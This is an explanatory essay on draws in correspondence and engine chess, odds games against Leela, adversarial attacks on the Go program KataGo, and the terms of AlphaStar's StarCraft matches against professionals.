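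In a world championship final, each player plays all the others at once, with 50 days for every ten moves. A final usually takes more than two years. In the first final, which began in 1950, about a quarter of the games were draws. The table shows later finals. The figures up to the 32nd final come from CCLA, an American correspondence chess club, and those for the 33rd come from *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025).

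| Final | Years | Draws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 52 of 120 | 43% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 of 120 | 36% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 of 105 | 68% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 of 120 | 75% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 of 136 | 93% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 of 136 | 89% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 of 136 | 88% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 of 136 | 93% |

The small fall in the draw rate after the 30th final doesn't mean that winning became easier. In the 32nd, one player lost 13 games. Of the 120 games that didn't involve that player, 116 were draws, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*.

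Edwards won that final with nine points, from two wins and 14 draws. One of the wins came from an opponent's clerical error. MercerMe's *Hopewell resident is correspondence chess champ* reported that three others had the same score, so a tie-break decided the title. Silver (2022), in *Jon Edwards wins the 32nd World Correspondence Championship*, congratulated Edwards but thought the result owed more to technical issues than to skill.

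ICCF normally breaks a tie by counting each player's wins. If the players are still tied, it uses the Sonneborn–Berger score, which adds up the scores of the opponents a player beat and half the scores of those the player drew with. The next tiebreak is the results of the games between the tied players.

None of this worked in the 33rd final. Aleksandr Dronov, a three-time champion, died during the event, and ten opponents received wins. Every other game was a draw. The ten therefore each had 8.5 points and one win, against the same opponent. Dronov finished with 3 points and the remaining six players with 8 each, so all ten had the same Sonneborn–Berger score:

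3 + ½ × (9 × 8.5 + 6 × 8) = 65.25

They had also drawn with each other, and ICCF declared all ten world champions. Its congress has since changed the rules so that adjudicators normally decide a dead player's unfinished games.

The 34th final started in December 2024 with 15 players, because ICCF couldn't find 17 qualified players who wanted to play. By August 2026, 54% of the games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!" (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). But correspondence chess still attracts players, and entries for the championship's preliminary stage rose by 23% in 2026.

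### Attempts to separate the players

ICCF's congress already had draws on its agenda in 2011. Among other remedies, ICCF later required a score above 50% for a promotion or a prize. This stops a player from advancing by drawing every game, but it also means that nobody advances from an event in which all games are drawn.

ICCF (2025) also gives organisers of individual events the option of a tie-break based on predicting the opponent's moves. It works like this:

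1. Before the tournament, the organiser chooses the range of moves that will count, for example moves 15 to 30.
2. With each move in that range, a player must also submit a conditional move, such as "if you take my knight, I'll take back with the pawn".
3. If the opponent plays the predicted move, the player gets a prediction point.
4. When a game is drawn, whoever has more prediction points gets one tie-break point. If they are level, Black gets it. When somebody wins the game, the winner gets the tie-break point regardless of the predictions.

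ICCF waives the 50% requirement in events that use this system. BdF's *Nachrichten vom Weltfernschachverband* lists guidelines for the system from October 2025 and its use in the Janko Bohak Memorial tournament. The system will usually produce a winner. But if an engine rates two moves equally, a player now has a reason to pick the less obvious one just to spoil the opponent's prediction, which has little to do with good chess.

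*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments now end in draws. Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposed scoring draws by the material left in the final position. A win counts 5–0, a draw counts 3–1 in favor of the player with more material, and a draw with equal material counts 2–2. A test with 13 strong players and 78 games began in November 2025, with Rutar's points used only to break ties.

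Rutar expects the scoring to discourage White from playing lifeless openings, because an equal draw would be a success for Black. A reader of Nickel's article objected that players would stop sacrificing pieces, since they would lose points for being behind in material even in a safe draw. This is a good objection, because players often have good reasons to give up material.

ICCF has also created a world correspondence title in Chess960, starting with the top players on its Chess960 rating list. Because the starting pieces are shuffled, players can't rely on opening databases, but engines can still analyse every position for days. The organisers of a Chess960 World Cup final that ended in June 2026 added another tie-break favouring the lower-rated player, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026).

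ICCF's Rules Committee discussed banning engines in a separate division in 2024–25, but the idea did not get a majority (Doren, 2025, *Report of the Rules Director*). Such a ban would be very hard to enforce because players are at home for two years and no one can watch them.

### Why engine tournaments use unbalanced openings

Draws become more common as players make fewer mistakes. The Spectator (2022) reported that 75% of games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches. Engines make even fewer mistakes than Carlsen. If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, a player can lose only by making a mistake serious enough to turn a draw into a loss, and top engines almost never do that from a balanced opening.

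The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), one of the two leading public engine competitions, therefore chooses openings close to the border between a draw and a win, where a small difference in skill can decide the game. Each engine plays each opening once as White and once as Black, so neither benefits overall from the better side.

Suppose engine A wins 60% of its games with the favoured side, White, while engine B wins 40%. All the other games are draws.

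| A has White | B has White | Score for the pair | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | Draw | 1.5–0.5 to A | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| A wins | B wins | 1–1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Draw | Draw | 1–1 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| Draw | B wins | 1.5–0.5 to B | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

Over 50 openings, or 100 games, A should win about 18 pairs and B about 8, for a total score of 55–45. The standard deviation of A's total is about 2.4 points, so A's expected score is about two standard deviations above an even 50.

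From balanced openings, A might win only 4% of its games with White and B only 1% of its own. The expected score would be 50.75–49.25, putting A about one standard deviation above even. The organisers would need more than four times as many games to get an equally convincing result.

Choosing openings with the right amount of bias is difficult. If there is too little, both games are drawn. If there is too much, White wins both and people call the opening "busted", according to an account of Season 23 republished by the African Chess Confederation. In one stretch of ten games in Season 27, White won both games in four of the five pairs and the other pair was also level, so neither engine gained ground, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 71-80* (2024).

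Jeroen Noomen chooses the openings for the final, which gives him some influence over the contest. For Season 26 he used openings from old masters' games, 18 of them played by the former world champion Mikhail Tal (*Season 26 superfinal games 1-10*, 2024). In Season 19, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were level after about half the games, then Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced. A different order or selection of openings could have made that match closer, but Stockfish has won too often since then for its success to depend on one person's choice of openings.

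ICCF has now borrowed this idea too. The forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (Uski, 2025) discusses a new correspondence event with TCEC-style openings. One of the event's players welcomed a tournament where 99% of the games would not be draws.

### Recent results

TCEC runs in seasons, with several leagues leading to a 100-game final. Stockfish beat Leela in every final from Season 23 to Season 28, with Leela scoring between 41.5 and 48 points. In the Season 27 final, 53 games had a winner, with Stockfish winning 35 and Leela 18, according to *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025).

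In Season 29, which finished in April 2026, the engine Reckless took Leela's usual place in the final. Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* described this as the end of an era. The thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) gives the score as 59–41 to Stockfish, slightly more one-sided than its recent wins over Leela. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reported that the title was also Stockfish's 12th in a row.

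Chess.com runs the other leading competition, the Computer Chess Championship, usually with faster games. Engines there also play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. Stockfish has won most of the recent events, and Chess.com's own engine, Torch, has been one of its main rivals there. Torch first entered TCEC in Season 29.

### Hardware and unfinished games

TCEC runs the engines on its own machines, so a developer can't win by bringing a more powerful computer. This makes the contest fair between engines that use ordinary processors, such as Stockfish and Reckless. But Leela needs graphics processors, and nobody can say how many of those equal a given number of ordinary ones. A commenter in the Season 29 thread suggested that Leela was given too much graphics power.

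Enthusiasts sometimes compare the speeds of Leela and Stockfish with those in AlphaZero's match against Stockfish, where Stockfish examined about 875 times as many positions a second as AlphaZero. They multiply Leela's speed by 875 and divide by Stockfish's, so a result of 1 means the same ratio as in that match. This makes seasons easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the original ratio was fair.

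TCEC also stops games early when the result seems clear. It awards a win if both engines rate the same side as far ahead for several moves, and a draw if both rate the position as level during a quiet stretch. Once few enough pieces remain, it takes the result from a tablebase.

Both engines have to agree because either can be wrong. In Season 27, Stockfish for a while evaluated its ending of queen against rook as a win, though it was a draw. ICCF is similarly cautious when adjudicators decide a correspondence game. A player who claims a win can't just cite an engine's evaluation, and normally has to explain how the win would come about.

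### Rybka and the question of original work

Engine competitions also need rules about who wrote the program. The most bitter dispute involved Rybka, which won the World Computer Chess Championship every year from 2007 to 2010. In 2011 the organiser, the International Computer Games Association (ICGA), concluded that Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, had copied from two other programs, Crafty and Fruit. It took away Rybka's titles, banned Rajlich for life and asked for the prize money back.

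The ICGA's rules required each entry to be the developers' original work and to name the source of any game-playing code by others. The case involving Fruit rested largely on Rybka's evaluation formula, which gives bonuses and penalties for features such as open lines for the rooks. Investigators took Rybka apart and found that its features and the way it calculated them overlapped with Fruit's far more than they would expect from independent work. Rajlich denied copying code but did not present a full defence to the panel.

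The critics, led by the computer scientist Søren Riis, made several objections:

- Fruit's code was public, and many programmers had learned from it. Using the same ideas is not the same as copying code.
- Rybka stored the board in a different way from Fruit, so Rajlich must have rewritten the evaluation even if the ideas were Fruit's.
- Much of the evidence came from early versions of Rybka, not the ones that won the later titles.
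- The panel included rival programmers, among them the author of Crafty.

Riis was close to the Rybka community, so he wasn't neutral either. The evidence of borrowing is strong, and Rajlich could have avoided most of the trouble by naming Fruit on his entry form. But the rule didn't make clear how much a programmer had to rewrite before the work became original, and a lifetime ban was excessive. In 2015 FIDE's ethics commission gave the ICGA a warning because the ICGA's rules provided no proper basis for the ban. The commission did not restore Rybka's titles.

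Neural networks have made it harder to judge whether an engine is original work. Stockfish, for example, has learned from Leela's evaluations without copying any of Leela's code. A rule written for hand-made formulas doesn't cover this case.

### The Stockfish licence case

Stockfish is free software under the GNU General Public License. Anyone may change it and sell the result, but they must give buyers the source code and the same rights to change and share it.

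In early 2021 ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, which was mostly Stockfish with a different neural network. Stockfish's developers complained that ChessBase had presented it as a new engine and had not met the conditions of Stockfish's licence. They withdrew ChessBase's licence and sued in Munich that July. They also objected to another ChessBase product, Houdini 6, which they said contained Stockfish code.

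The two sides settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed to stop distributing products containing Stockfish code, though it could regain its licence after a year. It also agreed to appoint someone to make sure it complied with free-software licences. Both this case and Rybka's were about unacknowledged work, but the Stockfish developers could go to court because ChessBase had broken the terms of their code's licence.

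### How Stockfish's developers test a change

Stockfish improves through thousands of small changes, most of them worth only one or two Elo points, which is too little to detect in a few games. The developers therefore use Fishtest, a system that runs games between the changed version and the current one on volunteers' computers. The two versions play pairs of games from unbalanced openings, as in TCEC.

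Fishtest uses a sequential test, which means that it checks the results as they arrive and stops once they are clear enough. It compares two hypotheses, for example that the change gains nothing and that it gains 2 Elo points. After each pair of games, it adds this number to a running total:

ln(probability of the result if the gain is 2 ÷ probability of the result if the gain is 0)

The change passes if the total reaches +2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. These limits come from ln(0.95/0.05) and keep the chances of a wrong pass and a wrong fail at about 5% each.

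Suppose two equal versions would each win 20% of the pairs, with the other 60% level. If the new version is 2 Elo points stronger, it wins about 20.6% and loses 19.4%. Each pair it wins adds ln(0.206/0.200), or 0.0296, and each pair it loses subtracts 0.0305. Level pairs add nothing. If the gain is real, the test takes about 15,000 pairs on average, or 30,000 games. A change that makes Stockfish clearly worse fails much sooner, which leaves the volunteers' computers free to test better ideas.

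A change normally has to pass two tests, the first with about ten seconds a side for the whole game and the second with about a minute. If a useless change has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has only a 1 in 400 chance of passing both. Contributors try so many ideas that a single test would regularly let useless changes through by chance. The developers also accept changes that simplify the code if a similar test shows that they don't make Stockfish noticeably weaker.

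Stockfish is tested mainly against itself, so a change that helps against the previous version might not help against other engines. Independent rating lists and tournaments such as TCEC provide some check on this. Games against people would not help, because both versions would win nearly all of them.

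## Can people still beat the strongest programs with a head start or a trick?

People can still beat the strongest programs in chess with a head start and in Go with a trick. A strong grandmaster with an extra knight and an hour or more to think can compete on roughly equal terms with the best chess program for games with a head start. In blitz, where each player has only a few minutes, the same program beats some of the world's best players even when it starts without a rook. In Go, amateurs have beaten superhuman programs without a head start, using a trick that researchers found by training another program to look for weaknesses.

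### Piece odds in chess

Chess players call a head start "odds". The stronger player removes one or more of their own pieces before the game, or lets the opponent make extra moves. Odds games were common in the 18th and 19th centuries, and Paul Morphy, the best player of the 1850s, often gave away a knight or a rook. *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* (Gersenson, 2015) gives rough values of 450 Elo points for "pawn and move" (the stronger player has Black and no king's bishop's pawn), 1,100 for a knight, 1,400 for a rook and 2,000 for a queen.

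Soon after Kramnik's loss to Deep Fritz, grandmasters began playing engines at odds, meaning with a head start. In 2007 Rybka beat Jaan Ehlvest 5.5–2.5 despite starting each game a pawn down. The next year Vadim Milov, then in the world's top 30, beat Rybka 4.5–3.5 in a match that included two ordinary games and others at various odds.

In 2015 the engine Komodo took over in these handicap matches, with 45 minutes a player plus 15 seconds a move. In August Petr Neuman, rated 2464, won three games, drew two and lost one. He had two extra pawns in the first five games, and won the last three of those by setting up a solid position and exchanging pieces. In the sixth he had "pawn and move", meaning one extra pawn and the first move, and lost in 34 moves. In September Sergei Movsesian, a former top-ten player, lost 4.5–1.5. He had pawn and move in four games, and in the other two Komodo started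 without a rook and he without a knight.

Nakamura played Komodo at the same speed in January 2016, according to Larry Kaufman in *Nakamura vs. Komodo*. He drew the first three games, in which his head starts were pawn and move, a plain extra pawn, and a rook against a knight. He lost the fourth, which he started with three free moves. Kaufman is a grandmaster who helped write Komodo and now tunes Leela's odds versions, so he is both the main source on these contests and an interested party.

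Strong players could still beat top chess programs that started without a knight. In 2020 David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 at these odds. He writes in *Knight Slays Dragon* that the final game, which he won on move 85, was so blocked that Komodo had no tactics to work with. Komodo's successor, Dragon, later played 21 knight-odds games in three matches against grandmasters, winning three, drawing eight and losing ten.

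### Leela's odds versions

| Date | Opponent | Leela gave | Human's time | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 sec a move | Lost 3–7 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 min + 10 sec | Won 15–3 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | 10 min + 5 sec, then faster | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 sec | Lost 3.5–4.5 |
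| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 sec | Won 8.5–0.5 |
| March 2025 | Alexei Sarana | Knight | 3 min + 1 sec | Won 12.5–0.5 |
| By mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| June 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 sec | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | Rook | 90 min + 30 sec | Won 22–9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 sec | Lost 14–20 |

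The version that lost to Navara used an ordinary Leela network. The developers then trained a special network on knight-odds games against an engine that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new network decisively beat Lenderman in an unofficial match and then beat Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. The Liang match began at ten minutes a player, and Liang could ask for a different time limit after every two games (Kaufman, *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match*).

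Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) billed the next match as the first at knight odds with a classical time limit. Benjamin, a former US champion, had advised IBM on Deep Blue in 1997. By 2025 his rating was 2473, well below his peak. He won the first two games and the match, but Leela saved a losing endgame in the last game, according to the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

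Top players have done worse at blitz. Caruana, then second in the world, managed one draw in nine games that same week, and Sarana did no better in thirteen (Kaufman, 2025, *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*). Nakamura expected an extra rook to help him much more than a knight had, and was surprised to lose again, although he had White in eight of the 14 games (Kaufman, 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*).

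Nakamura drew a match at queen odds in bullet chess, where each player has about a minute. In January 2025 Kaufman reported that Leela, playing without its queen, had 338 wins, 50 draws and 58 losses against the top bullet players on Lichess. People do better with slightly more time. Levy Rozman, an international master (the title below grandmaster), beat the queen-odds version 3–2 with five minutes a game plus three seconds a move.

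In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Four other grandmasters tried and failed before Xiong won the prize. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that beating the program took more than 70 moves on average, so even one extra second a move helped people a lot.

### Why assuming perfect replies loses

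An ordinary engine chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply. That is sensible in an even game, but an engine that starts a knight down is lost against perfect play. It then picks the move that loses most slowly, often by exchanging pieces, which makes the human's job easy. Kaufman criticised Komodo for allowing Nakamura a simple draw in one game, and wrote that in a handicap game it is a poor assumption that the opponent will see what the computer sees (notes reprinted in ChessBase, *WSJ on odds chess match Nakamura vs Komodo*, 2016).

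An odds engine needs to set problems that a person is likely to get wrong. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited, but gains no advantage over someone who always plays rock. Playing paper exploits that person but risks losing to scissors. Leela takes similar risks by avoiding exchanges, even when this makes its position worse, and by choosing pawn structures that people rarely see. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler thinks creating tension matters much more at odds than playing the best moves.

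Until 2025, searching further ahead could make Leela play worse when it gave odds. Kaufman (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, explains that a deeper search led the program to rate every option as hopeless. The developers therefore limited it to 20,000 positions a move at knight odds, which took about a second, and only 800 at queen odds. One forum member complained that Benjamin had received time odds of 100 to 1 as well as a knight. Kaufman replied that more time would have hurt Leela. After the first day he raised the limit to 30,000, because Benjamin had longer to think than the opponents used in testing. Leela won one of the remaining five games and drew four, but five games are too few to show whether the change helped.

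*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) presents a better solution. Leela uses the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo, which increasingly explores the replies that turn out best for the opponent. Joshi's version does this only for a fixed number of visits to each of the opponent's positions. After that, it samples replies in proportion to how often each had been visited by then, however good or bad they prove to be. It still uses the full search for Leela's own moves.

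Suppose Leela can play a safe move that gives it a 10% chance of winning, or a trap that wins against the natural reply but loses to one that is hard to find. An ordinary search eventually finds the hard reply, sends nearly all its visits there and estimates the trap's chance of winning at about zero. Joshi's search freezes the proportion of visits going to each reply. If 70% had gone to the natural reply by then, the search would keep estimating the trap's chance of winning at about 70%, and Leela would play it.

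Joshi tested both searches at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search, wins | Joshi's search, wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Joshi reports that the change was worth another 150 Elo points against people online. But some of what Leela does at odds is ordinary good chess. Kaufman points out that the side with less material should avoid even exchanges against any opponent, because being behind 8 to 9 is better than being behind 4 to 5.

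### What odds can measure

Matches on equal terms between people and engines stopped being informative once the engine won nearly every game. If an engine already 770 Elo points ahead gains another 200, the human's expected score falls from about 1.2 points in 100 games to about 0.4. Detecting that difference would take thousands of games, more than any grandmaster would play. Giving the human odds, or a head start, brings the score back towards 50%, where a few dozen games can reveal a large change in strength.

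With three minutes each plus two seconds a move, Leela scored 1.5 out of 6 against Navara and 8 out of 10 against Liang nine months later. If the two players were equally strong, that is a gain of about 430 Elo points. Sixteen games are too few for a precise figure, but without a head start for the human, Leela would have scored close to 100% both times, so the gain would not have been visible.

Odds games can also show how much people gain from time to think. At the Jerusalem event in the table, most players moved the pieces on real boards, and wins and draws earned prize money. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives Leela a performance rating of 2321 at rook odds there. In blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, it was 2909. By this comparison, the humans gained almost 600 Elo points from having about 90 minutes instead of three. That may be too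 high, because many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably better than their ratings, and Leela allowed weaker players early draws.

After Jerusalem, Kaufman estimated that in classical chess a fair opponent for Leela would be rated about 2400 if Leela started without a rook, and 2600 if it started without a knight. Adding Gersenson's values for the missing pieces puts Leela at 3800 or 3700, respectively, on the human scale. I would not put much weight on either figure, because Gersenson's values were rough estimates from 2015 and Kaufman now thinks a rook is worth only a little more than a knight at the start of a game.

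Odds results measure skill at confusing people from a bad position, not strength at ordinary chess. Leela's odds versions improved greatly in 2024 and 2025, while Stockfish kept beating the regular Leela in TCEC finals. Kaufman acknowledges that Stockfish might be even better at odds games if someone trained it for them.

### Extra stones in Go

In Go, the weaker player takes Black and places two or more stones before White's first move. White usually gets no komi, or only half a point to prevent ties. If fair komi is 7 points, a free move early in the game is worth about 14, because it turns a 7-point deficit into a 7-point lead. Two stones are therefore worth about 21 points, and three about 35.

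Top professionals now usually get a two-stone head start against a program, as Shin Jin-seo did in his match against KataGo. Ke Jie lost with the same head start in January 2018 to Fine Art, a program made by the Chinese company Tencent.

Lee Sedol ended his career with a three-game match in December 2019 against HanDol, a Korean program. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second on even terms and lost the third with two stones again. White kept a komi of 7.5 in the handicap games, so Lee's real advantage was about 14 points. HanDol lost the first game through a blunder that a decent amateur would have avoided, so Lee's win is weak evidence of the size of the gap. But the blunder hinted that Go programs could fail in ways unrelated to their usual strength.

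### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such failures. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to see what it would play, but could not see the numbers inside the network. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

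The training differed from AlphaGo Zero's in three ways:

- The attacker played KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own moves.
- When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. Like Leela at odds, it planned for the opponent's likely moves instead of the best ones.
- It started against early, weak versions of KataGo that did no searching, and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

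The first attacker exploited a scoring loophole by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all, and human players might reasonably call it a technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained the attacker again.

In the second attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group of its opponent's stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it, then loses all the stones in it and usually the game. An amateur would see the danger and either connect the ring to other stones or capture the group inside.

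This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions a move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Although it beat KataGo, which beats every professional, the attacker was not good at Go and lost to amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help during play. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained on.

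### Three failed defences

KataGo's developer began adding circular positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that defence and two of their own. In one, they ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo. Both of these defences worked well against the old attacks, so the researchers trained new ones:

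| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 version | Circular group | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 visits | 91% |
| Added positions, May 2024 version | Larger circular group | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Circular group, last attacker | 65,536 visits | 42% |
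| Nine rounds of training | Circular group, fresh attacker | 512 visits | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could recapture, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. The fresh attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the version it beat.

The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it seemed plausible that it had trouble following a long ring of stones. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, but circular attacks beat it too. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never learn to judge positions that neither side would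 choose to create.

The defences made the attacks harder to train when KataGo searched more, and the attacks no longer won almost every game. But the researchers say that the old and new circular attacks differ only subtly to a human, who finds them all about equally easy to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

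Wang and colleagues conclude that a program can be strong on average and still be weak in the worst case, and that making it stronger doesn't automatically fix its worst mistakes. Go should have been a favourable setting for avoiding such mistakes, since KataGo is far better than any human and trained entirely against an opponent playing to win.

A defender of KataGo could reply that these positions almost never arise in normal play, and that the test was unfair because nobody can test a person the same way. If someone could play millions of games against Ke Jie without him learning from them, they would probably find positions he misjudges too. The attack also doesn't diminish what professionals have learned about ordinary Go from AlphaGo and KataGo.

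I think the defender is right about the achievement but wrong to dismiss the weakness. Normally rare positions become common when an opponent can steer towards them, as Pelrine did in game after game. KataGo also couldn't adapt between games, whereas a professional who lost a large group this way would be unlikely to fall for it 14 times. Programs that don't learn during a match can generally be exploited repeatedly like this. MaNa's only win against AlphaStar, in their last game, also relied on repeating something the program handled badly.

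Whether KataGo counts as superhuman therefore depends on the match terms. It is superhuman against a professional who has never seen the trick. But if opponents could study a copy beforehand, as Kramnik could with Deep Fritz, the 2022 version was not reliably stronger than a well-prepared amateur. AlphaGo's opponents could not study a copy, but the program may well have had similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a separate project in which an attacker won 65% of its games against a replica of AlphaZero that played at about the level of a top professional.

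## On what terms did AlphaStar play TLO and MaNa?

AlphaStar played two professionals from the esports organisation Team Liquid, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). It won all ten games in December 2018, on terms that mostly favoured it. It lost a live game in January 2019, in which it had to move a camera around the map as people do.

### Eleven games

AlphaStar played TLO first, on 12 December, and won 5–0. TLO was a top professional with Zerg, but AlphaStar could play only as Protoss against Protoss, so he had to switch races. He prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss, according to Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reported that he put himself in the top 1 percent of Protoss players but not at professional level.

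MaNa was a much harder test. He specialised in Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. On 19 December, after another week of training, AlphaStar beat him 5–0 as well.

DeepMind kept both results secret. At Blizzard's convention in early November, someone had asked Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, whether people could play the program that day. According to Korzekwa, he answered that it was "still a bit early in the research". MaNa later said that he and TLO arrived at DeepMind's office in Team Liquid clothes, and that alarmed staff gave them DeepMind hoodies to cover up. Irpan (2019), who works in machine learning, found this funny in retrospect because DeepMind had dropped so many hints.

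DeepMind revealed the results in an online broadcast from London on 24 January 2019. It showed some of the recorded games, released replays of all ten, and ended the broadcast with a live game, which MaNa won.

### The terms in December

DeepMind calls each separately trained version of AlphaStar an agent. The table gives the terms of the ten December games.

| Term | What it meant | Whom it helped |
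|---|---|---|
| Map | Catalyst LE, a public ladder map, in every game | AlphaStar, which had trained on no other |
| Race | Protoss against Protoss | AlphaStar, especially against TLO |
| Game version | 4.6.2, already out of date | AlphaStar |
| Opponent | A different agent in each game | AlphaStar |
| View | Raw interface, with every visible unit on the map at once | AlphaStar |
| Controls | Commands sent directly to the game, without a mouse | AlphaStar |
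| Speed caps | 600 APM over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60 | The person |
| Delay | 350 milliseconds on average between seeing and acting | The person |
| Learning | Agents learned nothing during the match | The person |
| Average speed | 277 APM for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa, 678 for TLO | Neither, since this was a result and not a limit |

Vinyals listed the speed caps the day after the broadcast, when he, Silver and the two players answered questions on Reddit. He said the caps were based on statistics on human players, and that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard. If an agent went over a cap, the software ignored the extra commands.

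A cap of 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, and a cap of 400 APM over 15 seconds allows 100. An agent could therefore make 50 actions in five seconds and another 50 in the next five, but then had to stop for about five seconds. The caps did not limit how closely it could bunch the 50 actions within each five-second period. Blizzard's counter also counts some commands more than once, which helps explain why viewers saw figures as high as 1500 APM on screen.

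The average speeds make AlphaStar look slower than it was. TLO's 678 APM came largely from key settings that register many commands at once. DeepMind added a note about this five days after the broadcast and acknowledged that AlphaStar's bursts of effective APM were sometimes faster than either player's.

AlphaStar's 350-millisecond delay was also an average. Silver explained on Reddit that an agent looked at the game about every 250 milliseconds, took 50 to choose an action and lost another 50 communicating with the game. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* reported that during the broadcast he called the total "on the slow side of human players". But the agent chose how long to wait before looking again, so it could react much faster than 350 milliseconds when it had chosen a short wait.

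With the raw interface, AlphaStar didn't have to move a camera, but the fog of war still limited what it could see. DeepMind argued that the agents still had to divide their attention, and found that they switched between different parts of the game about 30 times a minute, much like the two players. However, a person who moves the camera from one battle to another loses sight of the first, while AlphaStar could keep both in view.

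The interface also helped AlphaStar against invisible units. A person sees these units only as a faint shimmer that is easy to miss. Vinyals said that DeepMind at first left the shimmer out, then gave the agents a signal that marked its position. Irpan describes a game in which MaNa built invisible Dark Templars, and AlphaStar started making Observers to reveal them the instant the Dark Templars came within range.

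The single map probably mattered less. DeepMind once forgot to set the map on its internal leaderboard, so the agents played on all the ladder maps. Vinyals said they were still quite strong, though not as good as on Catalyst.

### "Without any game restrictions"

DeepMind claimed in its announcement that the matches took place "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions". The Escapist objected that the human player faced many restrictions, starting with the choice of race.

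DeepMind's phrase is accurate if it means that the Protoss game was complete. AlphaStar and its opponents had every Protoss unit and building, a normal map and the usual fog of war, whereas earlier StarCraft programs had often played on simplified maps or with parts of the game removed.

DeepMind's description of the matches is misleading. In a professional match, the players choose their races and normally play on several maps, using the current version of the game. They also know who their opponent is and can study that person's earlier games. DeepMind even listed "superhuman capabilities" among the shortcuts that earlier programs had needed, and seeing the whole map at once is surely a superhuman capability. DeepMind disclosed the map, the race and the raw interface further down in the same announcement, so it wasn't hiding them, but it should have put them next to the claim.

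### How DeepMind made the agents

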